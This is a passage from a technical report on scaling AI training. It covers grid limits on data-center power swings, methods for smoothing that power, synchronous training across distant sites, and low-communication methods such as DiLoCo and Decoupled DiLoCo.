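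Some grid operators also limit how fast demand may change. Song and colleagues list limits of 10 MW per minute in Alberta and 60 MW per minute in Denmark. If a 1 GW job fell to 20% of its power after a failure, it would need 80 minutes to return to full power under Alberta's limit and 13 minutes under Denmark's. Both times are longer than the ten minutes a typical restart takes, so the site would need to use batteries or keep the chips drawing power during the restart.

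### Filling the idle moments with work

Software can smooth power use by giving chips extra calculations whenever the main job pauses. Choukse and colleagues built such a system, Firefly, which monitors each chip's activity and runs matrix multiplications until the main job resumes. Firefly could raise a chip's power to the rated maximum, and it slowed the main job by less than 5%.

Firefly needs no new hardware, but the extra calculations waste energy, and monitoring every chip each millisecond uses many CPU cores. The main job and the extra work also share part of the chip's software, so a fault in one can crash the other. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes a similar program, which the company validated on real training jobs.

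At $38 billion per gigawatt, a 5% slowdown at a 1 GW site is equivalent to leaving $1.9 billion of the site unused.

### Power limits on the chip

Nvidia's GB200 chips can smooth their own power use. Operators set how fast power may rise or fall, a minimum power level, and how long the chip should stay at that level after work stops. The chip reacts faster than external software, and customers don't have to change their training programs.

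Choukse and colleagues tested this on GB200s with an artificial load and a floor of 65% of rated power. They then simulated a 90% floor on the H100 trace, which increased energy use by 10.5%. If electricity for a 1 GW site costs about $0.6 billion a year, that adds roughly $60 million. The floor does not reduce the number of chips the site can run, because peak power stays the same.

The power floor cannot be set above 90% of a chip's rated power, and chips can briefly draw 110%. Power can therefore still vary by 20% of the rating, too much for a utility that allows a 100 MW job to vary by only 10 MW. The feature also wears out with use. Choukse and colleagues call its expected life reasonable compared with a chip's typical five years, but Oracle puts it at one to two years and does not consider the feature a practical long-term solution.

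### Batteries and capacitors

Energy storage can charge while the chips wait and discharge while they calculate, which avoids the wasted energy and can lower the site's peak demand. Choukse and colleagues favour storage in each rack, which keeps the power swings away from the rest of the building's electrical equipment. They simulated this on the H100 trace but report no hardware test.

Smoothing power demand over individual steps takes little storage. Suppose 100,000 H100s calculate for 16 seconds of every 20-second step and idle for four. To keep demand constant, storage has to absorb 53 MW for four seconds, or about 59 kilowatt-hours (kWh), roughly the capacity of one electric car battery. Peak demand from the chips would fall from 78 to 64 MW. The difficulty is charging and discharging the storage quickly enough, thousands of times a day.

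Starts, stops and failures need much more storage than the regular swings. If the same job stopped suddenly and its draw from the grid could fall by only 10 MW per minute, the storage would have to absorb about 3,700 kWh, over 60 times as much. Choukse and colleagues therefore recommend storage for the regular swings and chip controls for the rare large changes. Engineers have since proposed other buffers, including a combined storage system (*Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations*, 2026) and a filter (*Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI*, 2026).

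None of these methods keeps a site connected during a grid fault. To stay connected, operators have to change the settings of their backup systems, and sometimes the equipment. Savalia says that some existing sites cannot ride through faults, and that design changes can take years. Sites that disconnect also need to return to the grid gradually, because a sudden return would disturb it again.

### Effects on the size of a site

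Without smoothing, resonance could limit how many chips can run one job at a given site. In the lightly damped model, that limit is 66,900 H100s. If H100s could keep their power within 20% of its rated value, the swing per chip would shrink from 600 to 140 watts and the limit would rise to about 287,000. Energy storage could raise it further. The limit depends on how much the developer spends on smoothing and how strong the local grid is.

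Sudden load loss becomes a greater concern as sites grow. The 1,500 MW lost in 2024 came from about 60 connection points. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, with 2,263 MW of IT power planned, could cause a larger loss by itself. A grid operator might refuse to connect a site of that size until it can ride through ordinary faults, but better equipment and settings can meet this condition.

Building several smaller sites might help with both problems. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, simulated 7 GW of data centers on a model of the western US grid. Three large sites caused much stronger oscillations than seven sites of 1 GW each. The model grid was already unstable at some frequencies, so it probably exaggerates the effect. Power use at sites that train one model in step would also rise and fall together. Krajacic and colleagues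 show that the effects of these swings can then add up or partly cancel, depending on where the sites are.

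## Synchronous training across buildings and regions

A developer that cannot get enough power at one site can spread a job over several, but in synchronous training all the chips must finish each step together, so each site has to wait for data from chips that may be hundreds of kilometres away. Google and Meta have trained large models synchronously across several buildings. For longer distances, the public evidence is mainly one test by Nvidia, some small experiments and many calculations.

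### What distance changes

Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel one kilometre through optical fibre.

| Length of fibre | Delay in one direction |
|---|---|
| 10 km (nearby buildings) | 50 microseconds |
| 200 km (separate regions) | 1 millisecond |
| 1,130 km (Microsoft's sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta) | 5.6 milliseconds |
| 4,800 km (Epoch AI's example below) | 24 milliseconds |

The third row uses GeekWire's figure of roughly 700 miles between the two sites. Real routes are slower than straight fibre because cables rarely run straight and the equipment along them adds delay. Nvidia measured a round trip of 21 milliseconds between data centers in Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km apart, where straight fibre would take only 10. Hollow-core fibre, which some trading firms use, could cut the delay by about a third.

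Even over 10 km, the delay is significant compared with the 6.5 microseconds that a message takes inside one of OpenAI's clusters. The Grok-1 job analysed by Bonato and colleagues slowed steadily once latency rose above about 50 microseconds, so engineers cannot extend a cluster's existing network over longer distances without making other changes.

Long links also have less bandwidth per chip. *ScaleAcross Explorer*, by Li and colleagues at Meta, gives oversubscription ratios of about 1:3 to 1:8 between buildings in one region, and 1:8 or more between regions. If every chip sent data at once across a 1:8 link, a chip with a 100 GB per second connection would get at most 12.5 GB per second.

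Small messages waste much of even that bandwidth. An 8 MB message takes 0.16 milliseconds to leave a 50 GB per second network card and another 2.5 milliseconds to travel 500 km. If the sender waits for each message to arrive before starting the next, it uses 6% of the link's bandwidth with 8 MB messages and 94% with 2 GB messages.

Spreading packets over many paths, as OpenAI's MRC does, is also harder at long range. The network card must track every packet in transit, and one older Nvidia card can track only 512 per connection, or about 2 MB of data. At a delay of one millisecond, that limits each connection to about 16 Gb/s. More connections would raise the total, if the cards and switches can handle them.

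### Which parallelism crosses the long link

Tensor and expert parallelism exchange too much data, too often, to work well over a long link. That leaves data parallelism, with complete replicas at each site, and pipeline parallelism, with different layers at each site.

A rough comparison for two sites needs only a few quantities. Let N be the number of parameters, T the number of tokens in a batch, and d the model's width, meaning how many numbers represent each token between layers. With data parallelism, each site can add up its own gradients first and then send N numbers to the other. With pipeline parallelism, each token sends d numbers across the link in the forward pass, and d gradients return in the backward pass. If this happens c times per step in each direction, data parallelism sends less when

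N < c × d × T

For a width d of 16,000 and a batch T of 10 million tokens, d × T is 160 billion. With ten crossings, data parallelism sends less data than pipeline parallelism for any model with fewer than 1.6 trillion parameters. That includes most dense models but not the largest mixture-of-experts models. Adding experts increases the parameter count N without changing d, so data parallelism must exchange more gradients while pipeline traffic stays the same.

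Engineers often give each pipeline stage several separate groups of layers to reduce idle time, so the data returns from the last stage to the first after each round. Meta's dense production workload has one layer per group and would need hundreds of exchanges between buildings in every step if its pipeline spanned them. A V-shaped schedule, which runs through the stages in order and then back again, avoids these returns but requires more computation.

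With data parallelism, the chips can send the gradients for one layer while they work on the next, so only the last exchange cannot overlap with computation. Pipeline parallelism uses the link for every portion of the batch, and a late delivery can leave the next stage idle. A small batch has fewer portions, though, which can make pipeline parallelism the better choice even for a dense model.

Nvidia's software keeps most data-parallel traffic off the long link by splitting the all-reduce into three steps:

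1. The chips at each site add up their gradients, and each chip ends up with a different part of the site's total.
2. Each chip exchanges its part with a counterpart at the other site and adds the two together.
3. The chips at each site share the finished parts with one another.

However many replicas a site has, it sends only one set of gradients to the other site. The software also splits the exchange into chunks so the chips can keep computing while data is in transit.

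### Meta's production jobs

Meta has run jobs on about 100,000 chips across several buildings since it trained Llama 4. It uses data parallelism between buildings and pipeline parallelism between zones in a building. Tensor and expert parallelism stay within a zone, as does context parallelism, which divides long texts among chips.

With this arrangement, 11.3% of all traffic crosses between buildings. The 99th-percentile latency, which only one message in a hundred exceeds, is 85 microseconds between buildings and 40 within one. The extra 45 microseconds corresponds to about 9 km of fibre, though queues at switches could account for some of it. Switches mark only 0.05% of packets within buildings, and fewer than 0.01% of those between buildings, as delayed by congestion.

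These measurements show that the network performs well at this distance, but not how much training time the distance adds. Li and colleagues report high utilisation without giving a figure, and they have no equally large job in a single building for comparison.

### Tests on a small scale

To compare the two kinds of parallelism, Meta's researchers trained a dense 17-billion-parameter model on 64 H100s and limited the bandwidth between two groups of chips. Up to an oversubscription of 1:4, it made little difference which kind crossed the link. At 1:16, training steps were 28% shorter when data parallelism crossed it.

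That test split each batch into 44 portions. At half that batch size, the two methods were about equally fast, and with still smaller batches pipeline parallelism was faster.

A 40-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model gave the opposite result on 128 H100s. With 128 experts and 1:16 oversubscription, steps were 49% shorter with pipeline parallelism across the link than with data parallelism. Both results fit the traffic comparison above, but tests at this scale give little basis for estimating how large the difference would be on 100,000 chips.

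The testbed has spools of fibre up to 500 km long. The researchers timed individual exchanges between chips over these distances, but did not train a model over them. Exchange times rose in proportion to distance, except for all-reduces of 2 GB, which needed manual tuning beyond 100 km. In the training tests with a stated distance, the two groups of chips were only 10 km apart.

### Simulations of 100,000 chips

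Meta simulated larger systems packet by packet, using traces from production jobs. The next table shows how much longer a step takes for a dense model when the delay between buildings rises from 50 microseconds to one millisecond, equivalent to increasing the distance from 10 to 200 km.

| Share of packets lost | Data parallelism across the link | Pipeline parallelism across the link |
|---|---|---|
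| None | 7% longer | 10% longer |
| 0.02% | 30% longer | 93% longer |

Lost packets slow training far more than the delay itself does. The simulated network uses a common recovery method in which the sender takes a round trip to discover a loss, then resends the lost packet and everything sent after it. Packet loss between Meta's regions is more than 20 times as high as inside its buildings. A protocol that resends only the missing packets should lose less time, and the researchers suggest sending some redundant data in advance so that the receiver can recover from small losses without a resend.

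Reduced bandwidth had a smaller effect on this dense workload. At four times Meta's usual oversubscription, training steps took up to 6.6% longer with pipeline parallelism than with data parallelism.

In a separate simulation of about 8,000 chips, data parallelism slowed sharply at a delay of one millisecond. Each data-parallel group had 1,024 chips, so every chip sent only a small piece of data at a time, and latency took up most of the exchange time. Large jobs over long distances therefore need an all-reduce that works in stages, such as Nvidia's, instead of one long ring.

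ScaleAcross Explorer is a program that searches for the best way to divide a job for a given model and network. Its largest gain, a 65% cut in step time, came from the small dense model on a heavily oversubscribed link. In the simulation of 100,000 chips, where data parallelism between buildings was already the right choice, it improved on the engineers' own settings by only 1% to 8%.

### Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design

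In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI works out whether 23 sites across the eastern United States could train one model together. A 4,800 km ring of fibre connects the sites, and their total power demand is 10 GW, including cooling. They hold 51,000 racks of GB200s, or about 3.7 million chips.

The imagined model is a mixture of experts with 72 trillion parameters, of which 4 trillion are active for each token. It trains on 2,000 trillion tokens:

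6 × 4 trillion × 2,000 trillion = 4.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP

That is about 50 times the compute of GPT-6 Astra. At 30% utilisation, the chips would need 100 days if communication between sites took no time.

The batch size determines how long each step lasts. Epoch AI extrapolates the critical batch size to 1.1 billion tokens. At that size, the run has 1.8 million steps of about 4.8 seconds each. To add less than 5% to the training time, the sites must exchange their gradients in less than about 240 milliseconds at each step.

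At two bytes each, the gradients total 144 terabytes, or 1.15 petabits. They travel round the ring in both directions at once, so each link carries roughly one full set each way. With links of 6 petabits per second (Pb/s), the exchange takes

sending the data: 1.15 / 6 seconds = 192 milliseconds

travelling through the fibre: 4,800 × 5 microseconds = 24 milliseconds

switches at 23 sites: less than 1 millisecond

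The total is about 220 milliseconds, or 4.6% of a step. Even if the chips did nothing else during that time, the run would be less than five days longer.

A 6 Pb/s link has 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. Networks inside data centers can already reach such rates. Google's newest network can carry up to 47 Pb/s between two halves of a single cluster, according to Converge Digest. The smallest of Epoch AI's 23 sites would have 44 Pb/s of network capacity in its racks, enough for its two links to neighbouring sites.

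The network would cost about $410 million, with $290 million for buying and burying the fibre and $120 million for 5,500 switches. By comparison, Epoch AI puts the cost of the buildings at $90 billion and the racks at about $150 billion.

The $410 million appears to leave out the optical transceivers. Each link needs 7,500 channels of 800 Gb/s with a transceiver at each end, so the whole ring needs 345,000. At $10,000 each, they would cost $3.5 billion, over eight times as much as the rest of the network. That is still about 1.4% of the cost of the buildings and racks, so Epoch AI's conclusion that the network is affordable holds.

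Hardware failures are a more serious omission, since the design assumes that coordination within each site is already solved. At the lowest failure rate in Meta's data, one of the 3.7 million chips would fail about every 80 seconds, or every 17 training steps. The run would be feasible only if each failure removed a small part of the system and the rest kept running.

Data parallelism makes sense for such a sparse model, despite Meta's results, because the batch is enormous. If the model were 50,000 numbers wide, a pipeline would send 55 trillion numbers over a link each time the batch crossed it. The gradients amount to 72 trillion numbers, so data parallelism would send less than a pipeline if the batch had to cross the link at least twice.

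### When a smaller batch breaks the design

The extrapolated batch is 17 times as large as DeepSeek-V3's batch of 63 million tokens. A smaller batch shortens the calculation in each step but leaves the number of gradients unchanged, so exchanging them still takes about 220 milliseconds.

| Tokens per batch | Calculation per step | Time added by the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion | 4.8 seconds | 5% |
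| 365 million | 1.6 seconds | 14% |
| 220 million | 0.95 seconds | 23% |
| 63 million | 0.27 seconds | 80% |

The second row uses the critical batch size from Zhang and colleagues' formula, which allows less extra data than the one Epoch AI uses. All four rows assume that the chips are idle during the exchange. Overlapping the exchange with the backward pass would reduce the loss.

The design has almost no margin, because it misses its 5% target with any batch below about 1 billion tokens. Faster links would allow smaller batches, but a batch of 365 million tokens would need links of 21 Pb/s, and two of these would use nearly all of the smallest site's network capacity. Below about 115 million tokens, the 24-millisecond fibre delay alone exceeds 5% of a step, so no amount of bandwidth can meet the target on a ring this long.

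However, the 5% target does not give the shortest training time. By Bergsma and colleagues' formula, a run at a fifth of the critical batch size needs 40% fewer tokens than one at the critical size. With 220 million tokens per batch, the run would therefore reach the same quality about 30% sooner, even though exchanges would take up more of its time. This assumes that the chips within each site work as efficiently as before, which is doubtful when each chip processes only about 60 tokens per step.

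### Why one site may still come first

Although the calculation favours distributed training, Epoch AI gives several reasons why companies will connect sites only when they have no better option. Long links are additional parts that can fail. Scheduling, checkpoints and synchronisation are more complicated across several sites. Developers would also have to follow different local rules, find workers and materials in each place, and get permits to lay fibre across state lines.

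A single site is also safer if training methods change. Any method that works across distant sites would work at one, but a new method that needs much more communication might not work across several. Epoch AI notes, however, that the current trend is toward synthetic data and reinforcement learning, which are easier to distribute than pretraining.

Utilities may push developers towards several sites anyway. Requests to connect more than 200 MW take over 55 months to process, and a utility that builds power lines for one huge customer could lose a lot of money if that customer went bankrupt. If a smaller site closed, the utility could more easily find another buyer for its power.

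### Completed runs

In 2023, Google disclosed that it had trained Gemini Ultra synchronously across several data centers. It combined groups of 4,096 chips, using data parallelism between groups. The Gemini technical report describes the latency and bandwidth of Google's network as sufficient for ordinary synchronous training. Data Center Dynamics reports that Google used more than one data center partly because of space and power.

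Google trained a later model in the same way on newer chips. *Gemini 2.5* attributes the time not spent computing to reconfiguring the system after failures and to cases where reconfiguring did not work. It does not list distance as a separate loss, although short waits within a step may count as computing time. Epoch AI estimates that the run used between 2 and 20 groups of 8,960 chips and suspects that they were in two to four nearby buildings. If so, the run was similar to Meta's jobs and provides little evidence about training across regions.

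Nvidia's test covered a much greater distance. It trained Nemotron-4 340B on 3,072 chips, first with all of them in one data center and then with half in Chicago and half in Ashburn. Utilisation was 51% at the single site and 49% across the two, so the divided job ran at about 96% of the single-site speed.

This is good evidence that a 21-millisecond delay need not slow the training of a dense model much. But the test measured speed, and Nvidia does not report training the model to completion this way or give the bandwidth of the link. A job with 30 times as many chips would probably have shorter steps or a larger model, and either would require more bandwidth.

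### Announced capabilities

Microsoft announced in November 2025 that it had linked its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta. Its article *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a network of sites supporting a single training job but does not name a model trained on it. In the article, Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, says of training across regions that "nobody's really run into that problem yet". Microsoft did not finish its first Fairwater data center in Wisconsin until June 2026, according to WisBusiness' *Microsoft brings online ‘world’s most powerful supercomputer’ in Mount Pleasant* (2026).

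The sites are large enough to make such a job worthwhile. Epoch AI estimates that the Atlanta site alone has 636 MW of IT power and computing power equivalent to 769,000 H100s. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) reports more than 120,000 new "fiber miles" in one year, a measure that usually counts each strand in a cable separately. Epoch AI's ring, with 240 strands along 4,800 km, would need about 720,000 fibre miles, six times as many.

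Google has announced the largest cluster size. *What's next in Google AI infrastructure* (Vahdat and Lohmeyer, 2026) says that the company can connect 134,000 of its newest training chips in one data center and more than a million across several sites in one training cluster. For Nvidia's Rubin chips, it gives limits of 80,000 in one data center and 960,000 across several sites. It does not mention a completed run at any of these sizes or specify how far apart the sites can be.

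Nvidia sells equipment for the same purpose. Its Spectrum-XGS network adjusts congestion control to the distance between sites, and the cloud company CoreWeave planned to be among the first users, according to insideHPC's *The AI Superfactory* (2025). Shilov's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (2026) reports that Cisco and Marvell are also pursuing networks between regions.

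## Training across sites with infrequent synchronisation

Epoch AI's design needs petabits per second of bandwidth because its sites exchange gradients at every step. In DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training), each site instead trains its own copy of the model for many steps before exchanging results with the others. This needs far less bandwidth, and in the newest version training continues when a site fails. However, the copies diverge between exchanges, so the finished model may be slightly worse.

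### One round of DiLoCo

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, adapted the method from federated learning, in which phones or other devices train a shared model without pooling their data. Each round has five steps:

1. All sites start from the same weights.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own data for H steps with an ordinary optimiser.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the starting weights to get its total change.
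4. The sites average their changes, for example with an all-reduce.
5. A second, "outer" optimiser uses this average to update the starting weights, and all sites continue from the result.

For M sites, a round changes the shared weights θ as follows:

Δ = ((θ − θ₁) + (θ − θ₂) + … + (θ − θ_M)) / M

v = 0.9 × previous v + Δ

new θ = θ − 0.7 × (Δ + 0.9 × v)

Here θ₁ to θ_M are the sites' weights after H steps, and v is a running total of past changes, starting at zero. This outer optimiser, Nesterov momentum, worked best of those tested, with settings of 0.7 and 0.9.

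Suppose a weight starts at 1.00 and two sites move it to 0.88 and 0.92. The average decrease Δ is 0.10, and the momentum v is also 0.10. The new weight is 1.00 − 0.7 × (0.10 + 0.09) = 0.867, which is lower than the plain average of 0.90. If the average decrease in the next round is only 0.05, v becomes 0.14 and the weight still falls by 0.123, because the momentum carries over part of the first round's change.

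In the main experiment, a model with 150 million parameters first trained normally for 24,000 steps. Eight copies then trained for another 64,000 steps, exchanging results every 500 steps, and reached a perplexity of 15.02 (a measure of uncertainty about the next token, where lower is better). Synchronous training with the same total batch size and number of steps reached 15.30. Synchronous training with batches an eighth as large and eight times as many steps reached 14.72 with the same compute, but would take eight times as long.

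### Less data over the long links

The sites exchange data only once every H steps, but each exchange moves as much data as an ordinary gradient exchange. In Epoch AI's 10 GW design, the sites have about 240 milliseconds per step to exchange 1.15 petabits. With H = 100, they could take 24 seconds per exchange and lose only 5% of their time. Links of 48 terabits per second, about a quarter of the capacity of the transatlantic cable MAREA, would then be enough, compared with 6 petabits per second when the sites exchange data at every step.

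Infrequent synchronisation saves less bandwidth when conventional training can send gradients during the backward pass. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, simulated how much bandwidth Llama 3 405B would need between data centres to keep its chips computing 95% of the time. Conventional data parallelism needed 324 Gb/s. DiLoCo needed 34 Gb/s with H = 100 and 13 Gb/s with H = 300. Basic DiLoCo saves less than a factor of H because the chips stop during each exchange, so all the data must cross in a short burst.

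Streaming DiLoCo spreads out the burst of traffic by dividing the model's layers into fragments and exchanging them in turn (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025, *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*). With two fragments and H = 100, the sites exchange one at steps 100 and 200 and the other at steps 150 and 250. Splitting a 108-layer model into three-layer fragments cuts peak traffic to one thirty-sixth but leaves the total unchanged.

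The sites also keep training while a fragment is in transit. When the result arrives a few steps later, each site blends it with its own version of the fragment, which preserves some of the progress made in the meantime. Sending each number in 4 bits reduces total traffic too. In simulations of models with 1 to 100 billion parameters, Streaming DiLoCo needed 1 to 5 Gb/s to keep chips computing 95% of the time, compared with 100 to 300 Gb/s for conventional training.

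DiLoCo needs about two thirds more memory for the training state, because each site also stores the shared weights and the momentum. With Streaming DiLoCo, only the fragment of this extra data that is in use has to be on the chips. The rest can stay in the servers' ordinary memory, which cuts the overhead on the chips to about 2% for a 100-billion-parameter model.

### When sites are slow or absent

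Streaming DiLoCo still waits for every site, so one failure can stop them all. The 2023 experiments suggested this waiting was unnecessary, since perplexity rose by only 2.1% even when each copy had a 50% chance of missing any given exchange. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) replaces the exact global average with an approximate one that keeps the differences between copies small.

Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, let training continue without the missing sites. Their system divides the chips into independent groups, which can be at one site or far apart. A central program called the syncer runs on CPUs and holds the shared weights. In Google's experiments, the model had 24 fragments and training worked like this:

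1. Each group trains continuously. After every step, it tells the syncer how many steps and tokens it has processed since it last received each fragment.
2. One fragment is due for an update at each step. The syncer waits for a minimum number of groups to report, usually just one.
3. If there is time, the syncer waits a little longer for other groups. This grace window has to be short enough for the exchange to finish within two training steps.
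4. The syncer collects the fragment from the groups that have reported, combines their changes and applies the outer optimiser.
5. It sends the new fragment to all available groups. They replace their own version with it and carry on.

The syncer weights each group's change by the number of tokens the group processed multiplied by its tokens per step. A group that completes half as many steps as the others, with the same batch size, gets half their weight. A group that completes every step but processes half as many tokens, because half its chips are down, gets a quarter, and an absent group gets zero.

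After a short interruption, a group resumes with slightly outdated weights and receives new fragments on their normal schedule. After a long interruption, it copies the weights and optimiser state from a healthy group, which keeps training during the transfer.

The grace window makes a large difference. Google tested it with a 2-billion-parameter model on two generations of chips. The slowest groups were 18% behind the fastest even before Google added more variation.

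| Rule for each exchange | Goodput | Text score | Vision score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for all eight groups | 84% | 54.4% | 37.6% |
| Wait for one group | 100% | 51.4% | 25.7% |
| Wait for one group, then a grace window | 100% | 55.3% | 37.0% |

Without the window, the syncer usually updated the shared weights from a single group at a time. Goodput was perfect, but the model was much worse.

Another problem with adding groups is that their average change gets shorter, because the individual changes point in almost unrelated directions. The average of eight changes is about 35% as long as a single group's change, and the average of 16 is 25% as long. Google's researchers therefore average the lengths and directions separately for most of the model. With 16 groups, this raised the average vision score from 28.2% to 33.6%.

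### Simulated and real results

Google announced Decoupled DiLoCo in April 2026. The next table combines results from the paper and from the company's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026).

| Measure | Decoupled DiLoCo | Conventional training | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth across eight data centers | 0.84 Gb/s | 198 Gb/s | Simulated |
| Goodput at 1.2 million chips | 88% with eight groups | 58% if the job can shrink around failures, 27% if it cannot | Simulated |
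| Average benchmark score | 64.1% | 64.4% | Real training |
| Speed for a 12-billion-parameter model in four US regions | More than 20 times as fast | – | Real training |

The bandwidth figures are for a 5-billion-parameter model with one-second steps and chips that compute 95% of the time. Part of Decoupled DiLoCo's bandwidth saving comes from sending numbers in 4 bits. At 16 bits, it would need four times as much bandwidth, or 3.3 Gb/s.

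Even so, 0.84 Gb/s looks too low. Five billion parameters take up 20 gigabits at 4 bits each, and in a ring all-reduce among eight data centers, each one sends 1.75 times that amount. Spread over 24 one-second steps, this comes to about 1.5 Gb/s. The simulation may have allowed two fragments in transit to use the full link at the same time. Even at 1.5 Gb/s, the reduction in bandwidth would still be more than a hundredfold.

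The announcement's chart compares the 88% goodput only with the 27% figure. The 58% figure is a fairer baseline, because Google already trains with jobs that can drop failed hardware and continue on fewer chips. Decoupled DiLoCo does better because a failure interrupts only one group of chips. In the simulations, eight groups had about the same goodput as a single group with an eighth as many chips.

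All three goodput figures assume one failure per chip per year (8,760 chip-hours), about 3 to 9 times the rates measured at Meta. At Meta's rates, 1.2 million chips would fail about as often as 130,000 to 350,000 chips do in the simulation. Goodput would then be roughly 80% to 90% for a single group that can shrink and 96% to 98% for eight groups, so the advantage of eight groups would be 10 to 20 percentage points instead of 30.

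The benchmark scores appear to come from a 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens. The researchers ran real training but simulated hardware failures by removing parts of the system on a schedule. They used thousands of chips to represent systems with up to millions.

For the 12-billion-parameter test, Google spread eight groups across the United States with 2 to 5 Gb/s between them. Training ran at about the same speed as with all eight groups in one data center, so the method can hide the communication on slow links. The factor of more than 20 over conventional training is less informative, because the researchers gave conventional training no extra bandwidth and call the comparison "somewhat contrived". They report speed for this run but no benchmark scores.

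Independent groups also make it easier to use spare chips. In one experiment, a job with four groups grew to 16 whenever extra capacity was available. It finished in 62% of the original time, compared with 80% for conventional training with the same extra chips.

### The price in model quality

The best evidence on quality comes from Charles and colleagues, who trained hundreds of models of different sizes with H = 30. The table shows how much DiLoCo changed the loss (the error that training minimises) compared with conventional training on the same number of tokens. A positive number means a worse model.

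| Parameters | 1 site | 2 sites | 4 sites | 8 sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | – |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | – |

Training across more sites makes the model worse, but the penalty shrinks as models grow. On the study's scaling curve, offsetting a 1.1% higher loss takes about 25% more compute. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates from the same study that going from one site to eight is equivalent to cutting compute by a third. A simple extrapolation to 10,000 participants gives a sixfold increase in the compute required.

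It is less certain that the penalty disappears at large model sizes. The fitted curves imply that four sites should overtake conventional training well before 10 billion parameters, but the measured gap was almost constant from 2.4 to 10 billion parameters, at 0.26% to 0.29%. (The paper prints +0.18% for 4 billion parameters, but its loss figures give +0.27%.) Charles and colleagues predicted the settings for the two largest models from smaller models instead of tuning them, which could have made the results somewhat worse.

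The first column also matters for judging how much distance harms training, because DiLoCo improves training even at a single site, where it saves no communication. The outer optimiser itself helps, so a developer with one large site could use the same technique. Compared with single-site DiLoCo, two sites do not measurably raise the loss at 10 billion parameters, but four sites raise it by about 0.5%. *High dimensional theory of two-phase optimizers* (2026) gives a possible reason. In its simplified mathematical model, several copies produce noisier updates than one copy with the same total batch.

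Longer gaps between exchanges also reduce quality. In the 2023 experiments, perplexity was 2.9% higher with H = 1,000 than with H = 50. Charles and colleagues tested values of H up to 300 and found that the loss rose more slowly with H in larger models. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) explains that copies diverge further during a longer gap, so their average change matches the update from synchronous training less closely.

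DiLoCo's best batch size grows with the number of sites, which is an advantage unrelated to bandwidth. The fitted formula gives batches about twice as large for eight sites as for one. If this trend held at much larger scales, the larger batches would raise the latency wall.

Decoupled DiLoCo's results with eight groups are broadly similar to those of conventional training:

| Parameters | Text score, conventional | Text score, Decoupled | Vision score, conventional | Vision score, Decoupled |
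|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 55.1% | 54.4% | 38.2% | 37.6% |
| 5 billion | 62.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% | 47.2% |
| 9 billion | 67.8% | 68.0% | 56.2% | 55.3% |

Google's researchers conclude that the two methods perform equally well at every size, although Decoupled DiLoCo's vision scores are lower in all three cases. Longer training seems to close this gap. When the 2-billion-parameter model trained on 1.3 trillion tokens instead of 26 billion, Decoupled DiLoCo scored 0.4 points higher than the other method on text and 1.5 points higher on vision. With the shorter training, its vision score was four points lower with 16 groups than with eight groups.

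Other asynchronous methods have done worse. *GeoMesh* (Shin, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested one, HALoS, on a 150-million-parameter model. After the same number of tokens, the model's perplexity was 11.7% higher than with DiLoCo, because slow chips contributed updates computed from outdated weights.

It is also unclear how far compression can go. Google found that using 4 bits per number raised the loss by 0.09%, but using 2 bits raised it by 32%. Shin and colleagues nevertheless reached quality similar to DiLoCo's with one bit per weight, which records only whether the weight should rise or fall. They also send the average size of the changes in each part of the model and use a different optimiser from DiLoCo's within each site.

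A frontier developer would not need such extreme settings. It would probably have a few very large sites with fast links between them, so it could keep both the number of copies and H low.

### Training over the internet

Some groups have trained models on scattered computers connected by the ordinary internet, where bandwidth is far scarcer than between a large company's data centers. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, this way on a trillion tokens. According to Epoch AI, it used DiLoCo with H = 100 and sent each number in 8 bits. The computers typically trained independently for 38 minutes and then spent seven minutes exchanging results, so communication took about 16% of the time.

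The loss can be much larger on slower or less evenly matched hardware. Shin and colleagues ran DiLoCo on four different types of chip with links limited to 580 to 940 megabits per second. The fastest chip was idle 86.7% of the time, mostly because of the network and partly because it waited for slower chips.

In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) divided the layers of Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters, into seven pipeline stages and compressed the data sent between stages about a hundredfold. Computers holding the same stage occasionally averaged a small part of their weights in the background. Over 40 days, 330 contributors, mostly with consumer GPUs, trained the model on 500 billion tokens. The system was 63% as efficient as a conventional one using H100s, and the model was almost as good as one trained centrally. Low bandwidth therefore does not rule out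 training models of this size, but the run used only about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP.

The largest model trained with a method of the DiLoCo family appears to be Covenant-72B. It was in training at the end of 2025, and its developers published a report in 2026. At 20 tokens per parameter, a 72-billion-parameter model would need about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 1/1,600 of GPT-6 Astra's compute. Charles and colleagues measured quality only in smaller runs, the largest of which used 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, about 1/80,000 of Astra's compute.

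Epoch AI found that training runs conducted over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. It thinks these methods could work at frontier scale but doubts that internet projects will gather enough chips this decade. Large developers already have the chips, but none has published a DiLoCo run anywhere near the size of its main models.

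## Whether the limits cap one project's computing power

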